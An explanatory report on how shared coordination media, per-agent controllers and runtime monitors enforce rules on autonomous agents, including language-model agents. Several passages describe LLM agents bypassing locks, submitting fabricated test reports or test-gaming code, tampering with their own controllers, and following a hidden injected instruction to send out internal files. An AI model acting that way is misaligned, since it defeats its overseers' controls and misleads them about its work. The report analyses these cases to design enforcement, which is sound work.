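# Enforcing norms on autonomous agents through shared coordination media

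## What a coordination medium is and how a rule in it can bind an agent

A coordination medium is something shared through which separate agents interact, such as a message layer, a store of records, a ledger, a document or a market. Programmers have used such media since the 1980s to connect programs that have no information about one another. In the 1990s, researchers in multi-agent systems (the part of computer science concerned with many interacting programs) began to put rules into them. The operator of a market or a code repository usually cannot inspect or rewrite the programs that use it, but does decide what it accepts. Researchers have long asked how far that power goes, and the question has become practical now that companies run language models as agents, sometimes hundreds on a single project.

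In this report, an autonomous agent is a program or person that chooses its own actions and whose internals the rule-maker neither sees nor controls. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents, which pursue goals, from artefacts, the non-autonomous tools and resources that agents share. For example, an assistant program that books meetings is an agent, and the online calendar it uses is an artefact. In open systems, which strangers can join, Omicini's lecture course *Coordination Models & Languages* (2009–2010) takes it as a starting point that the designer assumes nothing about how an agent behaves.

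A norm, as the word is used here, is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, reserve the word for a regularity in behaviour that the members of a community maintain by rewarding and punishing each other, and that could have turned out differently in another community. Driving on the left is a norm in both senses, but a line in a configuration file that forbids more than five queries an hour is a norm only in the first.

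Omicini adopts a scheme for describing the medium that Ciancarini proposed in 1996. It consists of entities that interact, media that make the interaction possible, and coordination laws, which define how a medium behaves when an agent does something to it. Many media have hardly any such laws. A common message language, for example, lets agents exchange information but doesn't limit who may send what, or when. Omicini calls this enabling interaction and distinguishes it from governing interaction, where what an agent may do at a given moment depends on what the others have done.

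### Linda and the tuple space

The tuple space is the simplest medium on which to see all this at work. Gelernter, in *Generative Communication in Linda*, introduced it in 1985 as the basis of a programming language. A tuple is an ordered list of values, such as ("job", 7, "open"), and the tuple space is a shared store of them. Agents find a record by its pattern, not by its address or its author. Linda has three basic operations:

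- **out**("job", 7, "open") writes the record into the space, and the writer carries on at once.
- **rd**("job", 7, ?s) finds a record that begins with "job" and 7, copies its third value into the variable s, and leaves the record where it is.
- **in**("job", 7, ?s) does the same but removes the record.

If nothing matches, `rd` and `in` wait until something does. If several records match, the agent gets one of them, and the language does not specify which. No operation edits a record in place, so an agent that wants to change one has to remove it with `in` and write a new version with `out`. The 1985 paper spells `rd` as "read". The short form comes from *Linda in Context* (Carriero and Gelernter, 1989), which also describes a fourth operation, `eval`, for starting new processes.

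Two of Linda's properties matter for rules. First, Linda guarantees that removal is atomic, meaning that it happens entirely or not at all, so when two agents try to remove the same record, only one gets it. Second, Linda has no notion of permission, so any process can write anything to the shared space and remove any record from it, whoever wrote it. This was reasonable for Linda's purpose. Carriero and Gelernter treat the processes as black boxes, but in the applications they list, such as matrix multiplication and DNA sequence comparison, the processes are parts of one program and have no reason to work against each other.

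### Preventing a violation and punishing one

A designer who must deal with unknown agents can make a norm effective in two ways. Regimentation makes violations impossible because the medium blocks the action or gives it no effect. Sanctioning lets violations happen, then detects and penalizes them. For the rule that train passengers must pay, ticket barriers are a form of regimentation, and inspectors who issue fines are a form of sanctioning. "Enforcement" here covers both, as it does in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018). Many authors use the word for sanctioning alone, as in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015).

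Regimentation has drawbacks, even though it looks like the better option wherever it is available. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions for agents, names two. Someone has to be able to build the hard constraint, and the constraint allows no justified exceptions, such as a driver exceeding the speed limit in an emergency.

Sanctioning keeps that room but requires more of the agent. Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents that are unaware of norms, which an outside authority can still regiment, from norm-aware agents, which decide whether to comply based on their own goals, the penalty and how likely it is to be imposed. Anagnou and Salge add that punishment can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a stake. By their definition, which does not refer to feelings, an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently once that thing is harmed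 or put at risk. A fine therefore has no effect on the behaviour of a program whose choices do not depend on its balance.

### Where in the system a rule can sit

A small piece of mathematics helps to locate a rule. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, gives a general description of agents that coordinate through traces in a shared environment. (Biologists call this stigmergy; the term comes from work on termites.) Simplified a little, the description has these parts:

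- a state m, which is everything the medium currently contains;
- a set Adm of admissible pairs (m, a), where the pair is in the set if action a can be carried out in state m;
- an update rule U, which gives the next state, m′ = U(m, a);
- for each agent i, an observation Oᵢ(m), which is the part of the state that the agent sees;
- for each agent i, a response Rᵢ, which turns what the agent sees into an action or into doing nothing.

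The system runs in a loop. An agent observes the state, its response determines an action, and if the pair is admissible, the medium moves to the next state, which other agents then observe. An agent can also pick an action that is not admissible, in which case the medium's state does not change.

One norm might be that no agent may claim a job that another agent has already claimed. A designer can put this norm into Adm by leaving out every pair in which the action is "claim job 7" and job 7 is not open. The designer can instead allow all claims and put the norm into U, so that a late claim leaves the state unchanged. Paredes García works out a similar action, a write that changes a record only if the record's timestamp has reached a threshold. U can also impose a sanction, such as deducting credits from the late claimant. The remaining option is to leave Adm and U alone and assume that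 every Rᵢ, on observing "claimed", returns something other than a claim. The norm then holds only as long as the agents respond as assumed.

A short proof in the same paper shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim on a job is admissible only when the job's status is OPEN, and that the claim sets the status to CLAIMED and records a single claimant in one indivisible step. Suppose also that releasing a job or letting a claim expire never gives it two claimants. Then, if actions happen one after another, no job ever has more than one claimant. The proof is by induction over steps. At the start, no job has more than one claimant. An action that does not concern a job leaves its claimant unchanged, a claim can occur only when nobody holds the job and records one holder, and releases and expiries never produce two claimants by assumption. The proof does not depend on how the agents respond,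 so the result holds even if they are careless or hostile.

By contrast, in the paper's own model of a tuple space, each record has a status tag and every write is admissible in every state. Any agent can therefore overwrite any tag at any time, and any order among the agents comes from their responses alone.

Paredes García states the framework's limits explicitly, and two of its assumptions matter for language models. The first is that responses are deterministic, so the same observation always yields the same action. A language model usually samples its output, so the same board can lead it to different actions, and a norm implemented in its responses can hold only with some probability. If each of ten agents independently heeds a flag 99% of the time, the probability that all ten heed it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so at least one agent violates the norm on roughly one occasion in ten.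 The second assumption is that a response depends only on what the agent observes in the medium. Agents may also exchange private messages, but the framework does not track them.

### A job board in three versions

Suppose ten agents share a board of jobs, and the norm is that no two of them should work on the same job.

In the first version, the board is an ordinary shared table with a status column. An agent reads the status of job 7, and if it is "open", the agent overwrites it with "claimed" and its own name, then starts work. The other nine agents are supposed to leave the job alone, but this norm depends entirely on how they respond to the status. The scheme can fail even when every agent follows this rule, because agents 3 and 8 can both read "open" before either writes a claim, and then both claim the job and do it. A less scrupulous agent can also ignore a claim, replace another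 agent's name with its own, claim every job at once, or finish a job without updating its status.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a very similar case in practice. Language-model agents chose their tasks through a shared file, with a lock meant to stop two of them from taking the same one. Some agents held locks for too long or never released them. Others updated the file without acquiring the lock, which was only a convention and not required for writing. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed down to the throughput of two or three. The team then switched to a scheme in which a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it. In Paredes García's terms, this moves part of the norm out of the responses and into Adm, and Lin reports that it was simpler and more robust. It did not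 make the agents do good work, though, as they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The post gives no counts, so it is evidence that these failures occur but not of how often.

The second version of the board uses Linda's atomic removal. Whoever posts job 7 also writes a record ("token", 7), and an agent claims the job by executing in("token", 7). Only one agent can get the record, which removes the race between agents 3 and 8, whatever they were built to do. Working systems use similar schemes. In February 2026, Anthropic described a setup in which parallel Claude agents claim a task by writing a lock file into a shared repository. According to UT Austin course slides that adapt the scheme, any atomic claim will work.

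The token does not tie the claim to the work, so an agent can start on job 7 without it. An agent can also take the token and crash, leaving the others waiting for a record that never comes back, or it can collect all the tokens and keep them. A subtler problem is that plain Linda lets anyone write anything, so an agent can execute out("token", 7) a second time, and two agents can then hold a valid token for the same job. The proof above rules this out by assuming that releases never produce a second claimant, but plain Linda does not guarantee that, so somebody has to build the guarantee in.

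In *Coordination Artifacts*, Ricci and Viroli (2005) distinguish an artifact's own behaviour from its operating instructions, which tell agents how to use it. Their example is a task scheduler with two operations. An agent calls the first to ask for permission to start, and it returns a token when the agent's turn comes. The agent calls the second to report completion. The scheduler's own behaviour is to queue requests and serve them in order, while its operating instructions tell agents to ask first, wait, and report at the end. The designer can guarantee how the queue works but can only ask agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could still start work without a token.

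In the third version, finished work has to go into a repository, which accepts a result for job 7 only from the agent that holds the token for job 7. Linda alone can't enforce this rule, because in("token", 7) leaves no record of who removed the token. The medium must also store the holder's identity and be able to check it. An agent without the token can then still work on job 7, but the repository will reject its result.

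The holder can still submit an empty file, or a report of tests that it never ran. It can submit, under its own name, work by an agent that was not entitled to do the job. It can also hoard tokens unless they expire, but an expiry date also penalises honest agents that are slow. Any agent can try to bypass the repository, for example by e-mailing its result directly to the person who ordered the job. If that person accepts the result, the repository's rule has had no effect, even though no agent has broken it.

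### Three forms of bypass

An agent bypasses a norm when it leaves the norm without effect, and the job board shows three ways of doing so.

One way for an agent to get around a rule is to act outside the medium, as with the result sent by e-mail. Complete mediation, a term from computer security, rules this out by requiring every action that the norm concerns to pass through the medium. Whether mediation is complete depends on the norm. In the third version of the board, it is complete for "only the token's holder may add a result to the repository", provided that no agent can write to the underlying disk, but not for "no two agents may work on the same job", because the work takes place in the agents and not on the board.

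Another is to disregard what the entries in the medium mean. Every medium of this kind has a semantics, which defines what its entries should mean to the agents. For example, "claimed" means "leave this alone", but in the first version an agent can read the flag correctly and start the job anyway. A designer can remove some of this freedom by turning the meaning into a condition that the medium checks, as happens between the first version and the third. Later systems extend this approach with controllers between each agent and the network, or with reactions that the tuple space runs whenever an agent accesses it.

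The last is to make entries that are valid in form but false in content. The fabricated test report comes from the right agent, with the right token, in the right format, so the repository accepts it. Complete mediation and a stricter Adm don't help, because the medium can only check what it can compute from its own state. The repository could run the tests itself, which would catch this false report but not code written to pass those tests and do nothing else. At some point the norm depends on a person or another agent judging the content, and that judgement can be wrong.

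### Specified and learned agents

Where an agent's responses come from does not affect the guarantee for norms that sit in Adm or in U, but it matters a great deal for other norms. A specified agent's responses are written by a programmer, and someone can read or check them in advance. If all ten agents on the first board are of this type, and their owners are willing to show the code, a reviewer can establish that each agent heeds the flag. A learned agent's responses come from training, as a language model's do, and people know them mainly by testing. A thousand trials in which the agent left claimed jobs alone are good evidence about similar boards, but weaker evidence about a board with a different layout or an agent under pressure to finish.

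Anagnou and Salge point out that research on norms in multi-agent systems assumes that the agent contains a designed mechanism, which was reasonable when experimenters built the agents. Researchers may not know the mechanism inside a language model, so earlier results about how a population of agents takes up a norm do not automatically carry over to language models.

One clear advantage of learned agents is that a sentence in their instructions may be enough to explain what "claimed" means, so nobody has to program it in. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a move from logic-based rules to principles in ordinary language, which a language model can reason about when it faces a choice. But agents may not learn a norm without being told it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a debate among agents where access depended on invented norms,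 which the models could not have learned in training. Baseline language-model agents failed to learn the norms from interaction, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. When other agents followed the real norm but also had harmless quirks, the models copied both, and kept copying the quirks when the experimenters penalised it. This was one artificial setting, but the result is a reason for concern about any plan to sanction violations and let agents work out the rule from the penalties.

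### Commands and physical states

A medium has full control over its own records, which include everything on the job board, but many norms concern things other than records. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers buildings in which agents from different vendors control heating and power, and proposes that a simulation of the building check each command before it reaches the equipment. If the simulation predicts a breach of the rules, the command does not execute. This is regimentation of the command only. Tenants care about the norm that the flat stays above a certain temperature, and a medium cannot block a drop in temperature as it blocks a command. A cold night that the simulation did not predict, or an error in the simulation, can push the room below the limit even when every command followed the rules. Refusing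 a command can also contribute to the breach if nothing else is keeping the room warm. Ghoroghi therefore asks for a certified fallback that takes over after a refusal, and for monitoring after each permitted command to detect breaches that the check could not prevent.

Ghoroghi's paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of the scheme, but it identifies another difficulty in the design itself. Each permitted command uses some of the building's stored heat or spare electrical capacity, leaving less for the next one. If the medium judges requests one at a time, agents gain by submitting theirs early, so the medium needs another rule to divide the spare capacity among them.

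## Law-governed interaction: a query budget enforced by controllers

Plain Linda lacks permissions, so it has nowhere to put a rule that divides scarce capacity among agents. Minsky and Leichter (1994), in *Law-governed Linda communication model*, called Linda "very unsafe" for this kind of reason. Their remedy, law-governed Linda, keeps the tuple space but makes processes follow an explicit law when they use it. Minsky had already applied the idea to centralised systems and to message passing.

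Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), developed it into a general mechanism for messages between agents of any kind, because nobody can count on strangers' agents to follow a common policy voluntarily. Minsky, Ungureanu and Minsky, in *Safe Tuplespace-based Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (2001), brought the mechanism back to tuple spaces. They used it for secure bidding and for limiting the flow of requests so that no agent can overload the space.

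The running example in the 2000 paper is a database with many independent clients. If some clients send too many queries, others get no service. To prevent this, the policy makes each query use one unit of budget. A regulator hands out the units, and clients may pass them to one another.

### A controller for every agent

Minsky and Ungureanu define a group by four components: a law L, a set of agents, a control state for each agent, and the messages that the agents can exchange under L. They assume only that agents send and receive messages, so an agent can be a program or a person using a web browser. An agent's control state is a small collection of records about it, such as budget(3) or role(regulator), and the law determines what those records mean.

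Each agent also has a controller, a trusted process that stands between the agent and the network. (Electronic institutions, a later design, give every agent a similar go-between called a governor.) The controller holds a copy of the law and the agent's control state, which the agent itself cannot access directly. A message from agent A to agent B travels as follows:

1. A hands the message to its own controller. This counts as a "sent" event at A, one of the regulated events to which the law applies.
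2. A's controller evaluates the law for this event and A's current control state. The result is the ruling, a list of operations such as "reduce the budget by one" or "forward the message".
3. The controller carries out the whole ruling before it turns to A's next event.
4. If the ruling forwards the message, it reaches B's controller and causes an "arrived" event there. B's controller evaluates the same law against B's control state, and its ruling may deliver the message to B.

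The law is a function L(e, CSₓ), where e is an event at agent x and CSₓ is x's control state. An empty ruling means the event has no effect. In Paredes García's terms, the control states are part of the medium's state m, and the rulings belong to its update rule U.

The function has no other inputs, and a ruling can include only operations that x's own controller can carry out. A controller therefore needs no information about what is happening elsewhere in the group, so the scheme needs no central coordinator, even though every member is subject to the same law.

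The two controllers must also apply the same law. When A's controller forwards a message, it attaches a hash of its law, a short string computed from the law's text so that different texts almost never produce the same string. B's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law. If both controllers work correctly, B can be sure that A sent the message under the same law, without knowing anything else about A.

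To join a group, an agent first obtains a generic controller with no law loaded. The agent then applies to the group's secretary, a program that keeps the law and the list of members. The secretary loads the law and the agent's initial control state into the controller. After that, messages between members do not pass through the secretary.

### The budget law, rule by rule

At the start, every agent has budget(0) in its control state, and one agent also has role(regulator). Minsky and Ungureanu write the law in a restricted version of the programming language Prolog. In ordinary language, its five rules are:

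- R1: When an agent sends giveBudget(V), its controller forwards the message if the agent has the regulator role and V is an integer.
- R2: When an agent sends moveBudget(V), its controller checks that V is not negative and that the agent's budget is at least V. It then deducts V from that budget and forwards giveBudget(V) to the recipient, so the message changes its form on the way.
- R3: When giveBudget(V) arrives, the recipient's controller adds V to the recipient's budget and delivers the message, so that the recipient learns of the increase.
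- R4: When an agent sends a query, its controller checks that the agent's budget is above zero, deducts one unit and forwards the query.
- R5: When a query arrives, the controller at the other end delivers it.

Suppose the regulator gives client A three units, A passes one of them to client B, and A then tries to send three queries.

| Step | Event | Rules applied | A's budget | B's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
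| 0 | Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The regulator sends giveBudget(3) to A | R1, R3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A sends moveBudget(1) to B | R2, R3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A sends its first query | R4, R5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A sends its second query | R4, R5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A sends its third query | none | 0 | 1 |

At step 5, A's controller finds a budget of zero, so the condition in R4 fails. No other rule covers sending a query, so the ruling is empty and the database never receives the query. A gets no error message either, because the law has no rule for sending one.

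A cannot get around this by creating budget for itself. If it sends giveBudget(100), R1 fails because A does not have the regulator role, and the ruling is again empty. On the Linda job board, by contrast, any agent could write a second token. A also cannot spend its last unit twice by sending two queries in quick succession, because the controller deducts the unit for one query before it evaluates the next.

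The guarantee for the whole group follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose the regulator issues only positive amounts. Then, at every moment:

units issued = units held by agents + units in transit or lost + queries forwarded

Each rule preserves this equation. R1 issues units and puts them in transit, R2 moves units from an agent's holdings into transit, and R3 moves them from transit into the recipient's holdings. R4 turns one held unit into one forwarded query, and R5 changes none of the quantities. Since no budget falls below zero, the number of queries forwarded cannot exceed the number of units issued. As with the proof about job claims, this holds whatever the agents do, whether they are specified or learned.

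The law does not specify how the regulator should distribute units, and Minsky and Ungureanu suggest that it might give them to a few "managers" who supply their own staff. The law also does not ensure that a query goes to a database rather than some other agent, which they accept because a client has little reason to waste its budget that way. A more serious gap is that R4 charges one unit for any query, whether it asks for a single record or for everything in the database. The law therefore limits the number of queries but limits the load only indirectly, and an agent can save budget by combining many questions into one large query.

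### Returning unused budget within ten seconds

The five rules only react to messages. If A receives budget and then does nothing, the units go unused while other clients may need them. Minsky and Ungureanu therefore also require a client that sends no query for ten seconds to return its budget to the regulator.

The amended law implements this with a mechanism called an enforced obligation. A ruling can include an operation that sets a timer of a given type at an agent's controller. Unless a later ruling cancels the timer, it triggers an "obligationDue" event when it runs out, and the controller evaluates the law for that event as for any other. Under the amended law, the controller starts a ten-second timer when budget arrives. When the agent sends a query that its budget covers, the controller cancels all pending timers of this type and starts a new one. If a timer runs out while the budget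 is not zero, a new rule, R6, sets the budget to zero and sends the whole amount to the regulator.

For example, if A receives three units at second 0 and sends a query at second 4, it has two units left and a new deadline at second 14. If A sends no more queries, its controller takes the two units at second 14 and returns them, even if A doesn't cooperate or is no longer running. Minsky and Ungureanu contrast this with deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, which can express what an agent must do but can't enforce it.

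They call the action at the deadline a "sanction". In the terms used here, it is regimentation, because the controller removes A's ability to keep the budget rather than penalising A for keeping it. The controller can do this because the budget is only a record that it holds. If the obligation were to send a summary of the query results within ten seconds, the controller could not write the summary for A. It could at most penalise A for failing to send it, for example by taking away some of A's budget.

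Controllers enforce the rules as written, which may differ from what their writers intended. Suppose A receives three units at second 0 and two more at second 8, and sends no query. The first timer runs out at second 10, and R6 returns all five units, including the two that A has held for only two seconds. Two clients can also defeat the purpose of the amendment by cooperating. A receives three units at second 0 and moves them to B at second 9. When A's timer runs out at second 10, A's budget is zero, so the timer has no effect. B's timer would run out at second 19, but B moves the units back to A at second 18. If the clients keep passing the units back and forth this way, the regulator never gets them back, even though neither client sends a query.

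Rule R7 handles network failures. If a controller cannot forward a giveBudget message, it returns the units to the sender and notifies the sender. This can undermine the ten-second limit. If the regulator is unreachable when A's deadline comes, R6 takes A's budget, the message fails, and R7 gives the budget back to A. R7 does not start a new timer, so A can keep the units until something else sets one. A law's designer could fix this by adding one operation to R7, but the problem shows that even a law of seven short rules can need testing.

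### Membership and the reach of the law

Nobody has to join the group. Minsky and Ungureanu describe the exchange of messages under a law as "purely voluntary", and the controllers ensure only that messages sent under the law conform to it. But if the database accepts queries only under the budget law, anyone who wants to use it has to send queries under that law and stay within the budget.

The guarantee therefore depends on the database as much as on the controllers. If an administrator leaves an older interface open, clients can use it to bypass the budget law and send as many queries as they like. Mediation is then incomplete for the norm "no query without budget", even though every controller is working correctly. A member can also pass on queries for outsiders who have no budget of their own. Those queries count against the member's budget, but the law does not reveal whom they were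 for.

Minsky and Ungureanu state that the law deals only with messages and cannot respond to what happens inside an agent. For example, it can limit how often A queries the database, but it cannot prevent A from storing the answers or misinterpreting them. They suggest putting a policy into the law if it is critical to coordination and several different agents could violate it, and leaving other policies to the agents. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) extends the approach to entire systems. The controllers then also govern messages between the system and its environment, and they still do not depend on the components' code.

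The 2000 paper also covers only inadvertent violations, such as those from a bug or ignorance of the law. To prevent these, it is enough to use a controller from a reputable source, much as people trust their e-mail program. A malicious agent, however, could run a modified controller that never deducts anything from its budget. The hash would not expose it, because anyone with the text of the law can compute the correct hash and attach it to an unlawful message. Protecting against malicious agents therefore requires an authority to certify the controllers and the machines they run on. The sending controller must also digitally sign each message, and the receiving controller must check the signature. Minsky and Ungureanu had also built this version and described it in separate papers.

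For a budget among strangers, the restriction is serious because a client has an obvious motive to tamper with its controller to get more queries. With learned agents, the two kinds of violation are also harder to tell apart. A language model trying to get around a failed query might modify a controller on its own machine, even though nobody intended an attack. It is safer to assume that any controller an agent can reach needs the stronger protection.

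### What the controllers cost

Minsky and Ungureanu measure the delay from enforcing the law as relative overhead, the extra time a message takes under the law divided by the time it would take without it. An overhead of 1 means that the message takes twice as long. With a controller at each end, one message becomes three (agent to controller, controller to controller, and controller to recipient), and each controller evaluates the law once.

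Their estimates come from putting typical values into formulas. They assume that a message takes 100 milliseconds across a wide-area network, 5 within a local network and 0.1 between two processes on the same machine. They also assume 1 millisecond for each evaluation of the law and 2 milliseconds per message for a central coordinator. If each controller runs on its agent's own machine, the extra time is two evaluations and two short hops, or 2.2 milliseconds. The overhead is therefore 2.2/100, or about 0.02, across a wide-area network and 2.2/5, or about 0.4, in a local one.

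| Arrangement | Wide-area network | Local network |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers on the agents' own machines | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| The same, with queries skipping the database's controller | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| One central coordinator, not congested | 1 | 1.4 |
| One remote controller shared by both agents | 1 | not given |
| Separate remote controllers run by a trusted authority | 2 | not given |

Security accounts for the increase from 0.02 to 2. A's messages reach a controller on A's own machine quickly, but A's owner controls that machine and can interfere with the controller. Moving the controllers to trusted machines elsewhere prevents this, but each message then crosses the wide-area network three times instead of once. The formula also omits signing messages and checking signatures, which would add to the total. If clients may be malicious, the scheme is therefore slower than an ordinary central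 coordinator unless the two agents share a controller.

The assumed evaluation time was also optimistic. The controllers that Minsky and Ungureanu had built needed about 3.5 milliseconds, and they expected better compilers and a simpler language for laws to reduce this to 1 millisecond. With 3.5 milliseconds in the same formulas, local controllers have an overhead of about 0.07 across a wide-area network and 1.4 in a local one. If the coordinator's time grows in proportion, its overhead in a local network rises to 2.4, which is still higher than that of local controllers.

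The argument about scale depends less on these values. A coordinator that takes 2 milliseconds per message can handle 500 messages a second for the whole group. If n agents each have their own controller and communicate evenly, the group can handle about 500n messages a second. Also, an overactive client congests mainly its own controller, whereas a flood of messages to a central coordinator slows everyone down. In a test on a workstation of the time, one controller processed between 290 and 390 events a second while serving one to ten clients.

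Controllers can enforce any policy that a central coordinator could, because a law can redirect every message to one agent that acts as coordinator. But this brings back the bottleneck. Decentralised enforcement is mainly useful for norms like the budget, where all the relevant information concerns the agent about to act.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting an agent

The controllers belong to a larger class of monitors that watch a program's actions and intervene before those actions take effect. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules such a monitor can enforce if it can intervene only by stopping the program. His answer uses the distinction between safety and liveness, which computer scientists had developed to prove programs correct. A run is a sequence of actions, possibly endless, and a property is a condition that each run satisfies or violates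 regardless of other runs.

- A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Informally, nothing bad ever happens.
- A property P is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies P. Informally, it is never too late for the required good thing to happen.

"No client sends a query before it has logged in" is a safety property, and "every client eventually logs out" is a liveness property. "Safety" here does not refer to whether a system is harmless.

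Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different possible runs. It cannot allow a violation that a later action might make up for, because it cannot predict later actions and the run might end at any moment. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps or not at all. These three conditions define a safety property. Schneider adds the practical requirements that the monitor observe every relevant action and that the program be unable to alter the monitor's state. Minsky and Ungureanu's design meets the second requirement by keeping the control state in the controller, as long as the agent can't tamper with the controller.

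The budget rule, "no query goes forward when the sender's budget is zero", is a safety property, because a violation occurs the moment the query goes forward and nothing later can undo it. A monitor that can only halt programs could therefore enforce the rule, but it would have to shut A down at the third query. A could then never query again, even if B gave it another unit. Minsky and Ungureanu's controller drops the query and leaves A running, which Schneider's basic monitor cannot do.

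### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compare four kinds of monitor in *Edit Automata*. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An edit automaton can do all three. They judge each monitor by whether it is sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocked every query would be sound for the budget law but not transparent.

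Ligatti and colleagues prove that the extra powers do not let a monitor enforce more properties if the program can produce any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each action of a lawful run before it considers the next. Under these conditions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some unlawful beginning can still turn into a lawful run. The monitor has to alter that beginning in case the run stops there, but if the run continues and becomes lawful, the monitor has changed a run it should have left alone.

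The additional power comes from being allowed to wait. In one of their examples, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes apples, an edit automaton withholds that action. If the payment follows, the automaton releases both actions together, and otherwise it discards the first. For runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any property of this kind by holding everything back until the run so far is lawful. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to runs that may never end. There, edit automata can enforce every reasonable "renewal" property, which an endless run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. These include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither. ("Reasonable" means that a program can decide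 whether a finite run satisfies the property, and that doing nothing does not violate it.)

A monitor can delay its decision about an action only when nobody needs the action's result in the meantime. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. The same is true of database queries, because a client usually needs one answer before it can choose its next step. The controller can enforce the budget law without waiting, because it has all the information it needs when the query arrives.

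### Why the deadline is harder than the budget

Enforcing the obligation to return unused budget requires more than the power to halt A. Without a deadline, "unused budget eventually goes back" is a liveness property, because any finite run can be extended to include a return. Halting A would leave the unused budget where it is.

The ten-second deadline makes the rule a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed with no query and no return, no later action can undo the violation. A monitor that can only halt A still cannot enforce the rule. Schneider uses a very similar rule, that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, to show that such monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor could prevent a violation by stopping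 the program in time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this difference into the theory by separating controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The paper compares two rules. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and refusing logins during that time. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request, as long as the system keeps running. A monitor cannot enforce this rule. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the rule is still intact, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene, and it cannot prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

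The budget rule resembles the login rule because A could violate it only through an action that the controller can refuse. The obligation is more like the delivery rule, since A would violate it by doing nothing as time passes. Minsky and Ungureanu's controller can enforce the obligation only because it has a clock and can itself return the budget at the deadline if A has not. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies the same theory to data protection law, also assumes an enforcer that can track time and cause actions as well as suppress them. It calls a policy "transparently enforceable" if the enforcer can ensure compliance while intervening only when the policy would otherwise be violated. R6 roughly meets this standard, since it leaves A's budget alone until the ten seconds are up.

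A monitor can insert an action only if it can perform that action itself, and Ligatti and colleagues mention cases where it lacks a password or secret key, or cannot finish in time. The controller can remove the budget from A's control state at the deadline, but it can't guarantee when the units will reach the regulator, because that depends on the network. An obligation to return a record is therefore much easier to enforce than an obligation to answer a question, repair a machine or finish a job, which only the agent may be able to do.

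### The same kind of gate for language-model agents

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply a similar check to language-model agents with a tool called FORGE. It treats the agent as an untrusted black box that may attempt anything. Before an action such as sending an e-mail takes effect, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. Evaluation always ends with a definite result, whereas Minsky and Ungureanu had to rely on the designer of a law to ensure that its Prolog rules terminated. FORGE also returns structured feedback to the agent when it blocks an action, but a client under the budget law gets no explanation when its third query is dropped.

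The main difference is what the rules can refer to. A controller applying the budget law needs only the event and one agent's control state. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, which records what may have influenced what, possibly across several agents. One of its example rules blocks an e-mail to an outside address if the e-mail depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out internal files, and then opens such a file. When the agent tries to send the e-mail, the graph connects it to both sources, and FORGE blocks it whether or not the model recognises the trick.

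Schneider's theory helps to explain why such a rule blocks some harmless actions along with leaks. Whether information flows from a secret file to an e-mail depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. A monitor of a single run cannot compare it with other possible runs, so it can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule, as FORGE does. If the graph records that the file may have influenced the e-mail, FORGE blocks the e-mail even if the text has nothing to do with the file.

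This caution means agents get less work done, but the loss can be smaller than with cruder controls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE was about as secure as an existing defence based on information flow, while letting agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

The guarantee depends on conditions much like those for the budget law. Every relevant action must pass through the gate, the records must be accurate, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor or its rules. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy matches what the user wants. FORGE can translate plain-language instructions into Datalog, which makes policies easier to write, but it then enforces any translation mistakes as part of the policy.

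## Programmable tuple spaces: rules run by the medium itself

A controller can check a query against one client's budget without information about other clients. Many norms do require that information, because whether an agent may take a shared resource depends on who else is using it. One solution is to keep all the relevant records in one place and apply the rule there. *From Tuple Spaces to Tuple Centres* (Omicini and Denti, 2001) proposed a medium that can do this, the tuple centre, which is a tuple space with programmable behaviour. Agents use the ordinary Linda operations, but a programmer can attach reactions to them, small programs that the tuple centre runs when an agent writes, reads or removes a record. Without reactions, it behaves like a plain tuple space.

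Programmers write these reactions in a language called ReSpecT, and software called TuCSoN hosts tuple centres on machines across a network. Both come from a research group at the University of Bologna.

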